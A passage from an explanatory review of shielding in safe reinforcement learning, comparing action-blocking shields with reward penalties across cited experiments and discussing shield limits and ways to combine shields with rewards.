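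The unshielded agents lost 500 points for being caught or colliding, but this was a poor test of how well a penalty can work. Jansen and colleagues report only one penalty size, and with a discount factor of 0.8, a 500-point loss ten steps ahead counts for only 54 points. The Pac-Man agent had just three inputs: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. So no penalty could have taught it to react to a ghost at the far end of a corridor. The shield used the ghosts' positions and a model of their movements, so the comparison measures the benefit of this extra information as well as the benefit of blocking actions.

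Alshiekh and colleagues tested larger penalties for unsafe actions on a robot that had to visit coloured regions of a 9 × 9 grid in order, without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. An unshielded agent with large penalties never reached the maximum reward, but a shielded agent and an unshielded agent without the large penalties both did. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed.

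A penalty did better in a test from the 2025 overview, in which a drone had to deliver a package while another drone tried to hit it. Over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned from the penalty to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. The shield's advantage was in training, since the shielded agent learned in a fraction of the time and never collided.

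In the overview's other test, wind could blow the drone into a building. The unshielded agent learned to take the shortest and narrowest path. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk over 20 steps kept the drone slightly further from the buildings, and the shielded agents earned more reward. The unshielded agent could have taken the same path, so the problem was probably that it failed to learn the best policy for its own reward, rather than the penalty itself.

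### Agents that cannot see everything

A robot with poor sensors may not know exactly where it is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that tracks every position the agent could be in, given what it has seen and done. The shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards, whichever of the possible positions it is then in. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are.

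They tested the shield on six grid tasks with several learning algorithms. For one of these, REINFORCE, the table gives the average number of episodes per task, out of 5,000, in which the agent did something unsafe.

| Setting | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
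| Shield faded out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The unshielded agents did not always have a penalty to learn from. In one task, a rover with a limited battery had to cross a grid. It earned 10 points for arriving, and a collision only ended the episode, according to the technical appendix of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). A rover that was unlikely to arrive therefore lost nothing by crashing. In another task, the agent had to get through a maze with hidden traps. Hitting a trap subtracted 1,000 points in the version that *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) adapted from earlier work. The averages in the table thus combine tasks with very different incentives to be safe.

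When Carr and colleagues let the agents see the full state, even those without a shield quickly learned the optimal policy in every task. The poor results without a shield therefore had much to do with the difficulty of learning from partial information and infrequent rewards, and are weak evidence that no reward could have produced safe behaviour.

### What a shield needs and what it cannot do

A shield's reliability depends on the accuracy of its model. If the model leaves out a loose floorboard, the shield will let the robot step on it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Jansen and colleagues limited their calculations to ten steps partly because errors in a learned model accumulate over time.

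Carr and colleagues prove that if the agent only has to avoid certain states, the model can safely include transitions that never happen in reality, since these can only make the shield more cautious. This doesn't hold if the agent also has to reach a goal. If the model includes a lift that doesn't exist, for example, the shield could let the robot into a room with no way out.

Computing a shield can also take a long time. The classic Pac-Man maze has about 10⁵⁰ states. Jansen and colleagues reduced this to about 10¹² by leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger, and then analysed small parts of the maze separately. The largest maze still took about six hours. According to the 2025 overview, current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

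Blocking actions can make an agent safer but worse at its task. In the test with wind, a shield that allowed no risk sent the drone all the way round the building, which lowered its reward. The overview also notes that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) warns that an agent may fail to learn an optimal policy when a shield simply rejects actions, even if the shield has perfect information about safety. It proposes a shield that accounts for noisy sensor readings and adjusts the agent's action probabilities instead.

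Most importantly for temporal logic, blocking actions enforces safety but not liveness. A shield can keep the delivery robot out of the stairwell, but it can't stop the robot from standing at the depot forever. The shield of Carr and colleagues also blocks dead ends, so the goal always remains within reach. They prove that the agent will then reach the goal with probability 1, provided that it keeps trying every allowed action in any state it keeps returning to. But there is no limit on how long this takes. In a task that required escaping from a faster robot, an agent acting at random reached the exit in 8 per cent of episodes with the shield and about 1 per cent without it.

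A shield could instead force the robot toward its goal, but it is hard to say when the shield should step in, because the robot might have gone there by itself a little later. The fragment of logic in *SC2* leaves out requirements to reach a goal eventually, so these shields cover less of temporal logic than the limit-average reward machines of Le and colleagues, which can express every omega-regular objective. Jansen and colleagues' complaint that rewards cannot capture temporal-logic constraints in general applies at least as much to shields.

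### Using a shield and a reward together

In the simplest combination, the shield enforces safety and the reward covers only the task. The designer no longer has to weigh deliveries against falls, and can add potential-based shaping to help the agent learn, as den Hengst and colleagues did with their banking assistant.

A designer can also penalise the agent whenever the shield blocks its choice. The delivery robot would then lose points the first time it tried to pass the stairwell, without having to fall. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

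These penalties can also hinder learning. In a second grid, with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the optimal path ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for blocked choices. The penalty probably made that path harder to find. The penalty should not have changed which path was optimal, because an agent can avoid being penalized by choosing safe actions.

If the shield is stricter than necessary and an occasional accident is tolerable, the designer can gradually phase out the shield and rely on the reward instead. Carr and colleagues applied the shield with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The agent, which had already learned to complete the task, occasionally took an action the shield would have blocked and could learn from the result. As the table shows, this led to far fewer accidents than removing the shield all at once. They also tried giving more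 frequent rewards, which sped up early learning but seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. Shielded agents earned more than unshielded ones under either kind of reward.

In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) argue that existing shields take too much work to model and compute. They use a partial shield instead. The designer lists unsafe actions for only some situations, and the agent has to learn from the reward to avoid similar actions elsewhere. They assume a deterministic environment in which an unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the run, and conclude that such an action can never be optimal.

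This conclusion does not follow when the agent also loses points for ordinary steps. The warehouse robot that lost fewer points by crashing immediately than by driving for 50 steps meets both conditions. The shield would still block any crash on the designer's list, but otherwise the robot's safety would depend on the size of the penalty.
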